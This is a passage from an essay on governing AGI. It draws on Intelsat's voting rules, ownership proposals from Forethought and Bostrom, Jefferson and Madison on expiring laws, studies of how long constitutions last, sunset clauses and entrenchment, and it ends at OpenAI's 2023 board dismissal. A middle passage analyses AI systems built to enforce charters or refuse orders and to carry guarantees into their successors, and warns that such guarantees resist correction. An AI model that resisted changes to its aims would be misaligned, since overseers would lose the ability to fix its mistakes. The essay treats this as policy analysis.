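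Each member paid a share of the costs, based at first on estimates of its international telephone traffic, and had the same share of the votes. Forethought says the American share began at 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the votes and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so a share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9. The opening share was probably nearer 61 per cent.

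Some decisions needed more than a majority. The *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library, lists fourteen matters, including budgets and the choice of satellite, on which the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed some European support. If sixty days passed without a decision, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters, which equalled the combined share of Australia, Canada and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

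| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 | Privatisation, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share | About 60%, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, whatever its use | 21.8% of the new company |
| Basis of votes | Share of costs, from estimated use | Use, alongside an assembly with one vote per country | Shares |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 | A private company |

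The treaty set deadlines for the promised renegotiation. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. The treaty also settled some of the outcome in advance by requiring the permanent organisation to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, and give all its members a say in policy.

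However, the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States kept its majority for as long as the talks went on. The parties had aimed to finish by 1 January 1970, but the new agreements did not take effect until February 1973, after three conferences and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia.

The bargaining power of the United States' partners probably mattered more than the deadline, which could make the parties meet but could not make the United States give way. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and a global network was of little use without ground stations in other countries. The United States also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, in an international body where each country had one vote.

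The United States agreed to give up its majority later, and in return it got its way on the decisions it cared about most. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler, cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design required. These stations made it easier to reach poor countries, and the American military wanted them too. Once Intelsat had chosen that system, control over later decisions was worth less. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, did not appear until 1971 and stayed small.

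Intelsat changed again when new satellite companies began competing with it. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes their complaints that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Intelsat had 148 member countries by 2001, and its own decision-makers thought that agreement among so many governments took too long. On 18 July 2001 it transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and its investors received shares in proportion to their investments. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure that poor countries kept their connections.

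The United States' influence over Intelsat had fallen less than its voting share, because it could press for change from outside the organisation as well as within it. According to a U.S. congressional committee report, one privatisation bill would deny Intelsat direct access to the American market, the most lucrative in the world, until Intelsat privatised.

Intelsat's members changed its voting rules, its manager and finally its legal form without a war or a collapse, so it was correctable. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because owning satellites never gave Intelsat power over its members. The United States also had less to lose by giving up control, since it expected its lead to fade anyway. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead was growing might be less willing to do the same.

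### Three possible owners

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model and includes a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which already share intelligence or host essential parts of the AI chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless they had permission.

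The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Companies, individuals and countries that joined later could buy another 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries that kept certain rules. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies and individuals would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what the AI may be trained to do, releasing models and amending the treaty.

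The two-thirds rule might restrain the United States less than it appears to. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and non-voting shares did not count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of 77 shares, or 67.5 per cent, just enough to pass any major decision on its own. The main proposal would restore the allies' veto by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. The draft treaty omits that condition, so anyone who turned the draft into law would need to add it back.

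In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model that relies on shareholders instead of a treaty. One or more companies would build AGI under ordinary corporate law and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, perhaps with a 20 per cent limit for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom argues, mainly on practical grounds, that property law already exists and is well tested, whereas a treaty could take years, and that foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned.

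Bostrom suggests that shares might carry different numbers of votes, for example one for an ordinary share and 1,000 for a founder's share. If the company issued a million ordinary shares and 1,000 founders' shares, the founders would hold about 0.1 per cent of the shares but half the votes. These numbers are only illustrations. Bostrom would like votes to be widely held, but founders often want to keep control. At Alphabet and Meta, a few people hold controlling stakes even though anyone can invest in them.

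The third design is a project run by one government, often compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Forethought grants that it might be less bureaucratic and easier to secure than an international project. Voters could in theory remove the people in charge, but secrecy could make that difficult. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Roosevelt's vice president, Harry Truman, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

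| | Who could remove the leaders | Who could change the terms | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's coalition | Member governments, though the United States has a majority alone | Two-thirds of the votes, which always requires American consent | Citizens of countries outside it, who have no vote |
| Bostrom's open company | Shareholders, through the board | Shareholders for the company's charter, the host government for the law | People too poor to buy shares |
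| American national project | American voters and Congress, if they know enough | Congress and the president | About 96% of humanity |

The main check on a private AGI project is that its government could take it over. But for the open company, Bostrom would make a takeover as hard as possible, with foreign data centres, legal obstacles and public pledges, so that investors feel safe. The government could still forbid a dangerous product or halt the development of new models. If the company ignored such an order, though, the government might need to enforce it with the powers it had promised not to use.

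Shareholders might not be a reliable check either. They might pay as little attention as the East India Company's stockholders did, and they would have a financial reason to keep a reckless leader who was making them rich, even if people who owned no shares bore most of the risk.

### Who should count, and for how much

The three designs distribute influence by treaty, by wealth and by citizenship, and each basis has its own problem. For Forethought's design, the problem is how to weight countries' votes. In its earlier essay, Forethought rejects one vote per country because citizens of about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much influence as an American. It rejects one vote per person because AGI might let a country multiply its population quickly, with digital citizens or children raised by robots. The fastest-growing country could then outvote everyone else.

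Forethought would therefore fix each country's share, but fixed shares become unfair as populations change. Suppose two members each have 50 million people and half the votes. If one grows to 500 million, each of its citizens has a tenth as much influence as a citizen of the other. Fixing the shares is a sensible precaution if a country increased its population to gain power, but not if millions of people moved there to escape a war. Members could revise the shares when the interim charter ended, although those with too many votes would have a reason to refuse.

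Intelsat's voting rules offer a possible compromise. Under its definitive agreements, members' votes changed with their use of the system, but the American share could not exceed 40 per cent. An AGI project could allocate votes by population, with a similar limit on each country's share. No single country could then gain control through population growth, though several fast-growing countries still might if they acted together.

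Forethought would also give authoritarian countries little formal power. It argues that replacing a single ruler with a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a good argument that avoiding dictatorship comes first. But the remaining billions would have no more say under the coalition than under a dictator, so the argument does not show that leaving them out matters little.

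Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 per cent thought so, which is still a large minority. These answers are only a loose guide to how people would want to govern AGI.

Excluding autocracies could also provoke China into a race or a conflict. Forethought would invite China to buy shares and vote as a later member, but with at most 23 per cent on sale, China could never block a major decision by itself. Bostrom's company would also be open to Chinese investors. He doubts this would persuade rivals to give up their projects today, but thinks it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

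Countries outside the coalition could still benefit if they stayed in what Forethought calls good standing, by not training very large models without permission and not attacking members. They would receive part of the profits, access to some models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. But only members would have a vote on who was in good standing.

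In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that sharing would be in America's interest, since 80 per cent of an enormous pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The expected share is the same either way, so the argument depends on extra wealth mattering less to a country that already has plenty. That holds for a country that mainly wants to be rich and safe, but one that wants to dominate its rivals might prefer the gamble.

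Bostrom's proposal depends on wealth, and the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of it. Bostrom replies that a national project would be even more unequal, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96.

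Both figures probably understate how concentrated power would be. Americans would not all have equal influence over a secret project, as Bostrom concedes, and founders' shares could concentrate the company's votes far more than its profits. The comparison also leaves out the fact that a poor American has the same vote as a rich one, while a poor shareholder has very few votes and many people have no savings to invest. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares on their behalf. That would spread the profits more widely, but would give people a say only if they controlled the fund.

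### Would a temporary charter still bind the project?

Forethought's draft treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's. Members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought thinks people will design a better world government once they have had longer to think and can ask advanced AI for advice.

They may well be wiser by then, but the weaker members would have less bargaining power. America's partners renegotiated Intelsat while America's lead was shrinking. The AGI talks could take place soon after an intelligence explosion, when the project's lead over everyone else might be greatest. The draft also has no fallback if members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree to anything else.

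Forethought's plan includes safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half the computing power would be in other founders' territory, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres, and the model would be encrypted so that nobody could unlock it without two-thirds of the founders. These measures could protect the allies during development, but would protect them less once someone had copied an unlocked model or the project had built data centres without the switches. They would also do little if the project's managers became more powerful than all the member governments, including the American one.

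A charter might bind a stronger project if the AI enforced it. The draft would let members set limits on the AI's aims, for example to stop it from being loyal to any one country or person. An AI that reliably obeyed the charter would refuse an order to ignore the deadline, and it would enforce the charter better as it became more capable. Members would then have to trust that the AI had no hidden loyalties and that its successors would behave the same way.

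Patell and Guest (2026) examine that last problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Ordinary promises are weak for two reasons. The penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or the prospect of overwhelming power changes the existing leaders' aims. Spending money to show good faith does not help much, since an aggressive country would gladly pay the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

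A stronger guarantee would be an AI that refused to help threaten other countries even if its operators asked. But that AI might help design a successor that would not refuse. To prevent this, each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the chance of it surviving twenty generations would be about 36 per cent. Twenty generations might not take long during an intelligence explosion.

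Nobody yet knows how to make even one AI system refuse such requests reliably. Outsiders would also have to check that the United States had no secret systems and had not altered the ones it disclosed. Even an AI that always refused could invent something for a peaceful purpose, and people could later turn it into a weapon.

A guarantee that survived every generation would also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's aims if they discover a mistake, and the guarantee would by design resist such changes. Patell and Guest warn that a method able to preserve respect for sovereignty indefinitely could preserve a badly chosen or malicious principle just as well. A temporary charter would be even harder to guarantee, because the AI would have to protect the interim rules from everyone until the right moment and then accept new ones from the right people.

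Outsiders may not need a permanent guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible or whether the United States would abuse it, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States might eventually become strong enough to take the chips back or do without them. Until then, the arrangement could give other countries time to catch up or negotiate permanent terms.

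## Constitutions, expiry dates and the power to amend

Intelsat's founders called their agreements interim and promised to renegotiate them. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then American minister to France, wrote to James Madison that all laws and constitutions should also be temporary, lapsing after nineteen years.

### Jefferson's arithmetic and Madison's reply

*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* begins with land and debt. Jefferson takes it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it yields but do not own it outright. If a man could pledge his land to creditors for ever, he might spend several generations' income in his own lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson reasons that a whole generation has no more right to do this than one man. He argues that no law stands above two successive generations,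 so neither owes the other more than one independent nation owes another.

To find out how long a generation's decisions can bind, Jefferson first imagines people who are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one year. Real populations mix ages, so he turns to a table by the naturalist Buffon that lists 23,994 deaths by age. A society with that many births a year, and deaths at those ages, would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would die within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years. Young people coming of age would take their places, so the adults who had accepted a law would no longer be a majority.

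Jefferson illustrates the point by supposing that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa, promising no interest for nineteen years and 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. (A 5 per cent loan would cost that much if the unpaid interest compounded for nineteen years.) The borrowers could spend the money and leave the whole cost to their successors, who in Jefferson's view would owe nothing. He applies the same reasoning to constitutions, and calls enforcing one for longer than nineteen years "an act of force, and not of right".

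Jefferson thought laws should expire unless their supporters renew them, even if the living have the power to repeal any law they dislike. He argued that this power would be enough only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and legislators take bribes or follow their own interests.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but did not fit the course of human affairs. He argued that a constitution that kept lapsing would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each renewal would give factions a reason to form. If the people failed to agree in time, they would have no government.

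He also thought that some debts should pass to the next generation. The living inherit improvements that the dead made to the land, and people not yet born benefit from a war that repels a conqueror. Nineteen years might be too short to pay for either. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws. If those laws also expired, property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and shrewd people would profit at others' expense.

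Madison saw no solution except tacit consent, the idea that people accept a law if they do not object to it. Majority rule itself depends on an earlier agreement to accept majority decisions. If silence could never count as consent, every young adult would have to agree expressly to majority rule before any law bound them.

Much of the disagreement is about laws that neither side has the votes to pass or repeal. Suppose it takes 60 per cent of a legislature to do either, and 45 per cent support a certain law. If the law is permanent, it survives, because its opponents have only 55 per cent. If it has an expiry date, it lapses, because its supporters cannot reach 60. The date changes the outcome only for laws with between 40 and 60 per cent support. Jefferson was thinking of bad laws that a minority could protect. Madison, who was thinking of good laws that a minority could end, pointed out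 that the obstacles Jefferson listed would hinder renewal as much as repeal.

Jefferson has the stronger argument about consent, since people's silence is poor evidence that they accept a law they have no practical way to repeal. But Madison was right that letting a law lapse can be more dangerous than keeping a bad one, especially when that law determines who governs. Madison would still have liked the United States to adopt Jefferson's principle as a curb on burdens that one generation might unjustly impose on the next, but he had little hope that it would.

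### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied the constitutions of independent states since 1789 and found that only half last more than nineteen years, which is close to Jefferson's number. Jefferson based his number on how fast adults die, but constitutions mostly end for other reasons, such as wars, coups and rulers who find them inconvenient.

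*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier working paper, identifies 792 constitutional systems, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. It counts a constitution as having ended if a government suspended it, or replaced it without following the constitution's own amendment procedure. About 7 per cent ended within two years, and only 19 per cent were expected to last fifty.

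*Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins, 2009) reports that a constitution's risk of ending peaks at about age fifteen and is roughly a quarter lower by age fifty. Constitutions may become stronger as people get used to them. But the weakest also end first, which would lower the average risk among the survivors even if no constitution became stronger.

Lifespans also vary by region. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, calculates a mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada, and 15 years for Latin America and the Caribbean. The first figure would be about three years lower without Britain's unwritten constitution, which he dates from 1689. None of the 25 countries in the first group has adopted a new constitution this century.

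Elkins and his colleagues found that flexibility was the most important feature in helping a constitution last. They estimated how easy each constitution was to amend, using its amendment rules and how often countries with similar rules had amended theirs. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Courts with the power to interpret the constitution also helped, and were associated with a yearly risk of the constitution ending that was about 43 per cent lower.

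Inclusion, meaning broad participation in making the constitution, had a more limited effect. Constitutions ratified by a referendum or an elected assembly lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum is often a formality. Detailed constitutions also lasted longer, which surprised the researchers, who had expected long documents to become outdated quickly. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, suggest that people who can agree on details probably trust one another, that precise rules are clearer in a crisis, and that interest groups will defend a document that promises them something. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known, so they need testing on other data.

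Norway is the best example of flexibility. It has never replaced its 1814 constitution, but parliament has amended it 316 times in 67 different years. An amendment must be proposed in one parliament and approved by two-thirds of the next, after a general election. At first only men with property or a government post could vote. Amendments extended the vote to taxpaying men in 1884, to nearly all men in 1898, to taxpaying women in 1907 and to all adults over 25 in 1913. The constitution also barred Jews from entering the country until parliament removed the ban in 1851.

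The United States Constitution has lasted even longer without much flexibility, inclusion or detail. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of their book, Elkins and his colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked past the age of 117 and lived to 122. This one exception does not disprove the average pattern, but it shows that a country can keep a constitution for reasons that cannot be found in its text.

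Later research also weakens the finding on flexibility. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) found that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. A country that copied Norway's rule might therefore not get similar results.

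Lasting a long time does not prove that a constitution is correctable either. In the working paper's theory, a constitution usually ends because a head of government wants to exceed its limits. If it is easy to amend, he can change the limits legally and the constitution survives. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended theirs to run for office again. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and he abolished it in 1937. The amended constitutions did better by the study's measure, but in both cases a ruler escaped a limit on his time in office. Mexico's presidents, by contrast, have obeyed a strict one-term limit since 1917.

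Frequently replacing a constitution is no better evidence that people can correct their government. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions between 1844 and the time of the working paper, most of them under authoritarian rule. The book's *Conclusion* reports that countries with enduring constitutions tend to be richer and more democratic, but also finds some signs that periodic replacement has benefits. Rich democracies may have less reason to replace their constitutions, so the association does not show that endurance made them rich or democratic.

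### What happens when the date arrives

Legislators rarely change a constitution before something goes wrong. Oancea and Bisarya explain in *Constitutional resilience* that most changes need large majorities or popular support, which are hard to gather unless some event creates demand for change. An expiry date could prompt a review without a crisis. Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record in ordinary law.

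Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, about a week after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting the Act's powers for about 25 years, then replaced them with a permanent law in 2000. Few legislators wanted to be blamed for an attack that followed their decision to let an anti-terrorism law lapse.

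The Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, had sixteen surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending one of the others, section 215, which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress let the section lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. The 2015 deadline gave reformers an opportunity they might not otherwise have had, but earlier deadlines had achieved little while most of the public did not know about the programme.

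A renewal can also preserve an outdated rule. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 made states with a history of racial discrimination seek federal approval before changing their election laws. In 2006 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to extend this requirement for another 25 years. But Congress did not revisit the hardest part of the law, the formula for choosing the states, which still used figures from the 1960s and early 1970s. The Supreme Court struck down the formula in 2013, largely because it was out of date.

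Texas has had more success putting expiry dates on state agencies. Since 1977 most of them have faced abolition, typically every twelve years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. A permanent commission with its own staff first investigates each agency, holds public hearings and recommends changes. Texas has closed dozens of agencies this way and reorganised many others. Other American states passed similar laws in the late 1970s, but several later dropped them because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom closed an important agency.

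These cases are too few to show how often sunset clauses lead to a real review. They suggest that an expiry date works best when someone outside the body under review has the time and authority to investigate beforehand. The twenty-year renewals of the East India Company's charter worked partly because Parliament could demand accounts and the Company's critics knew when to organise.

An expiry clause can also fail because the law it limits gives too much power to the people who want to renew that law. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was to last four years. By 1937 every party except the Nazi Party was illegal, and a Nazi parliament renewed the Act. Parliament renewed it again in 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

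### What no majority may change

West Germany drew a different lesson from the Enabling Act when it adopted its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1949. The Enabling Act had passed as a constitutional amendment, with the two-thirds majority that the previous constitution required, after the government had arrested or driven out many opposing deputies. The Basic Law therefore protects some principles from amendment by any majority. Protecting a rule from ordinary repeal is called entrenchment, and the American and German constitutions do it in very different ways.

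| | United States, Article V | Germany, Article 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for an amendment | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states | Two-thirds of the Bundestag and of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments |
| What no amendment may touch | A state's equal vote in the Senate, unless that state agrees | Human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, the division into states and their part in lawmaking |
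| Amendments made | 27 since 1789 | More than 60 since 1949 |

Article V of the US Constitution allows almost anything to be changed, though usually with difficulty. Americans could lawfully abolish elections if enough legislators agreed. The states can also call a convention to propose amendments, but they have never done so. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law makes most changes easier, but its third paragraph forbids any that would affect a few basic principles. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that one ranking put both countries in the group with the hardest constitutions to amend, yet Germany has made more than twice as many amendments in about a third of the time. History News Network's *Jefferson Expected the Constitution to Last 19 Years. Where are We Now?* argues that the last meaningful American amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. The only one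 since, which delays changes in Congress's pay until after an election, took effect in 1992, more than two centuries after Congress proposed it.

Unamendable clauses work mainly by helping people to act together against a ruler who breaks them. As Elkins and colleagues explain, a citizen who confronts a ruler alone will probably lose, so each person waits to see what the others will do. A written rule helps them agree that the ruler has broken it, and makes them more likely to resist together. A ban that everyone knows about is especially useful, because a ruler who breaks it cannot claim to be following the proper procedure. But an unamendable clause cannot physically stop a coup. Tunisia's 2014 constitution put several provisions beyond amendment, yet its president suspended parliament in 2021 and introduced a new constitution a year later.

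People can entrench the wrong things. Until 1808, Article V protected the import of slaves from amendment. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Fiji's 2013 constitution protects the legal immunity of people who took part in earlier coups. Germany's list is easier to defend because most of it protects the means by which Germans can change everything else.

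### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law lists things that no amendment may touch, but it does not list itself. A two-thirds majority might therefore try to delete it first and then abolish democracy. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this manoeuvre, arguing that the paragraph would be pointless if anyone could remove it so easily. The American guarantee of equal votes in the Senate also seems not to protect itself from amendment.

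In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that no amendment rule could lawfully authorise its own replacement. Suppose a constitution allows amendments only by a two-thirds vote, and parliament uses such a vote to change the requirement to a simple majority. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it. In logic, the conclusion of a sound argument cannot contradict one of its premises.

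Ross thought that even if the rules apply at different times, the first until Tuesday and the second from Wednesday, something must still carry authority from one to the other. He proposed an unwritten rule that people must obey the authority named in the amendment clause until it names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. The written clause can change under this rule, which is itself unchangeable.

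The American philosopher Peter Suber disagreed in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He accepted that self-amendment looks contradictory, but noted that legislatures do it and courts accept the results. In his view, an amendment rule is valid because officials and citizens accept it, and they can keep accepting it even if nobody can derive it from an earlier rule without contradiction. The history of the United States supports him. The Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, required all thirteen states to approve any change. The present Constitution required only nine to bring it into force, and it became law because people accepted it.

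Suber also invented a game, Nomic, in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules start out "immutable", but players can vote unanimously to make them changeable and then amend them like any others. A group can thus protect a rule strongly without making it permanent.

Suber gives the better account of how law works in practice, but acceptance offers little protection by itself, because people can accept a change that ends their power to make further changes. Suppose two-thirds of a parliament votes that all future amendments will need 90 per cent. That majority could then lose every later election and still block amendments with just over a tenth of the seats. A sensible precaution is to require that any rule raising the threshold pass by at least the majority it would impose. New Zealand's parliament has a procedural rule of this kind. In Canada, by contrast, most amendments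 need the consent of the federal parliament and seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the population, but a change to the amendment procedure needs the consent of every province.

### Removing rulers without bloodshed

If a constitution must protect some part of itself from change, its drafters need a way to decide which part. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested one in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. He thought this was a better question than who should rule, which political philosophers had asked since Plato, because any answer, whether the wise, the workers or the majority, might put bad people in charge. For Popper, the crucial difference between governments was whether people could remove them without bloodshed, for example by an election, or only by a successful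 revolution.

This criterion explains why a democracy may forbid its own majority to abolish elections. Popper's case for democracy is that people will make mistakes and need to be able to undo them. A majority that ended elections would take that power from later majorities, including one made up of the same people after they had changed their minds. If democracy instead meant that the majority was always right, the ban would be inconsistent, because a majority might want a tyrant.

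The criterion is narrower than correctability because it leaves out who can change the rules and who can find out that something is wrong. Keeping an order correctable would therefore also require protecting a free press, independent courts and a workable amendment procedure.

### Temporary rules and the long reflection

The term Jefferson proposed for laws depends on how fast people die. If everyone lived to 81, and there were equal numbers of adults at every age from 21, the term would be thirty years, because half of those adults would have died by then. If nobody aged, very few laws would expire. A society that could copy digital minds would have the opposite problem, because new citizens might outnumber the old ones within a day.

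In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill cites Jefferson and proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them. He suggests a term of twenty years, or one measured in "subjective" time, which would end once computers had done a set amount of computation. Digital minds that thought a thousand times faster than humans would have nineteen years of experience in about a week, so a calendar term might feel endless to them. Measuring computation would deal with this, but whoever controlled the computers could then hasten or delay the deadline.

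He thinks temporary commitments make most sense for questions that people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space. He suggests that some limits on claiming those resources could take effect only after a certain event, such as the space economy growing to 1 per cent of the Earth's. Countries might accept a limit more readily while it does not yet restrict them.

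Ord's *The Precipice* applies a similar idea to the whole species. He recommends that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there. It should then spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, on what he calls the long reflection, considering what kind of future would be best before trying to achieve it. Most people would go on with ordinary lives during this stage, and humanity could act without a complete answer. It would put off only bold and irreversible steps, such as redesigning human nature, until it was confident enough about them.

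*AGI and Lock-in* describes how institutions could support such a period of reflection. A group that is very unsure what it wants might make the conditions for discussion so stable that only the outcome of the discussion could change them. An AI-run institution that enforced a constitution for its founders could enforce these conditions instead. A smaller group in power could do the same, but then only the rulers would do the reflecting, and everyone else would have to live with their conclusions.

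Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 blog post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that irreversible change can come from many small choices about technology, work and culture as well as from a few dramatic decisions, because after a few decades the combined effect of the small choices is extremely hard to undo. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would have to control daily life far more closely than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson also worries that world governments decay, so people might end the reflection with worse institutions than they had at the start.

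Hanson's objection is strong against an attempt to stop all change in the world. It is weaker against a treaty that banned only a few actions, such as claiming other star systems. But culture would keep changing under such a treaty, so the people who finally made the decision might have values that the treaty's drafters would have hated. The drafters could not prevent this without the intrusive government that Hanson fears.

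Leaving every rule temporary would be risky too. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, a society that has the same chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. To keep its options open indefinitely, it would have to keep lowering that chance, which requires some lasting protections. A ban on permanent dictatorship does little good if it must be renewed by a vote every twenty years, since a would-be dictator would need to win only one of those votes.

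Such protections are probably easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be strongest, because a country or company that has pulled ahead has less reason to accept limits. But people who act early know less and may entrench their own prejudices, as Congress tried to do in 1861. This favours a short list of protections that covers ways of finding and correcting mistakes and leaves most other questions open.

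### One rule that should expire and one that should not

Suppose that a future world assembly needs 60 per cent of the votes to pass anything, and the governing party holds 45 per cent of the seats, enough to block any proposal. People have begun to make digital copies of themselves, and the assembly adopts a rule that a person and all of their copies share one vote. This prevents a rich candidate from winning an election by making a million copies of herself. But copies who have lived apart for thirty years may have become different people, and the rule would then deny them votes of their own.

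The assembly has good reason to make this rule expire after twenty years. Two years before the date, an independent commission would report on how far copies had diverged from one another and how the rule had affected elections. The assembly would also have to decide in advance what would happen if it failed to agree on a new rule. If the old one simply continued, those who benefited from it could block any change. If there were no rule, nobody would know who could vote, and Madison's fear of a country without a lawful government might come true. The assembly could instead let a randomly chosen jury of copies and original people set a rule for the next five years, so that neither side could count on getting its way by refusing to agree.

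The assembly also adopts a rule requiring a general election at least every five years. If this rule expired after twenty years, the governing party, with only 45 per cent of the seats, could block its renewal and stay in office without holding another election or staging a coup.

An expiry date is useful for a grant of power, because the people who hold the power must then ask for it again. After 1689, England's Parliament passed the law on army discipline for only a short period at a time, so a king who wanted to keep an army had to keep summoning Parliament. An expiry date on a limit to power weakens the limit, because rulers escape it if they can block its renewal.

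The election rule should therefore have no expiry date, and no majority should be able to abolish elections. The details could still change, since five years might prove too long or voters might want a different way of counting votes. The rule could let the assembly shorten the interval between elections at any time by an ordinary 60 per cent vote, but lengthen it only if a newly elected assembly approved the change again, as Norway requires for constitutional amendments. Members who wanted longer terms would then have to stand for election before they could get them.

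## The charters of today's AI companies

The charters of the leading AI companies already determine who can remove their leaders. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a body that ordinary shareholders do not elect chooses most or all of the directors. Of these two bodies, only OpenAI's has dismissed a chief executive, and he returned within five days.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, which did not require anyone else's approval.

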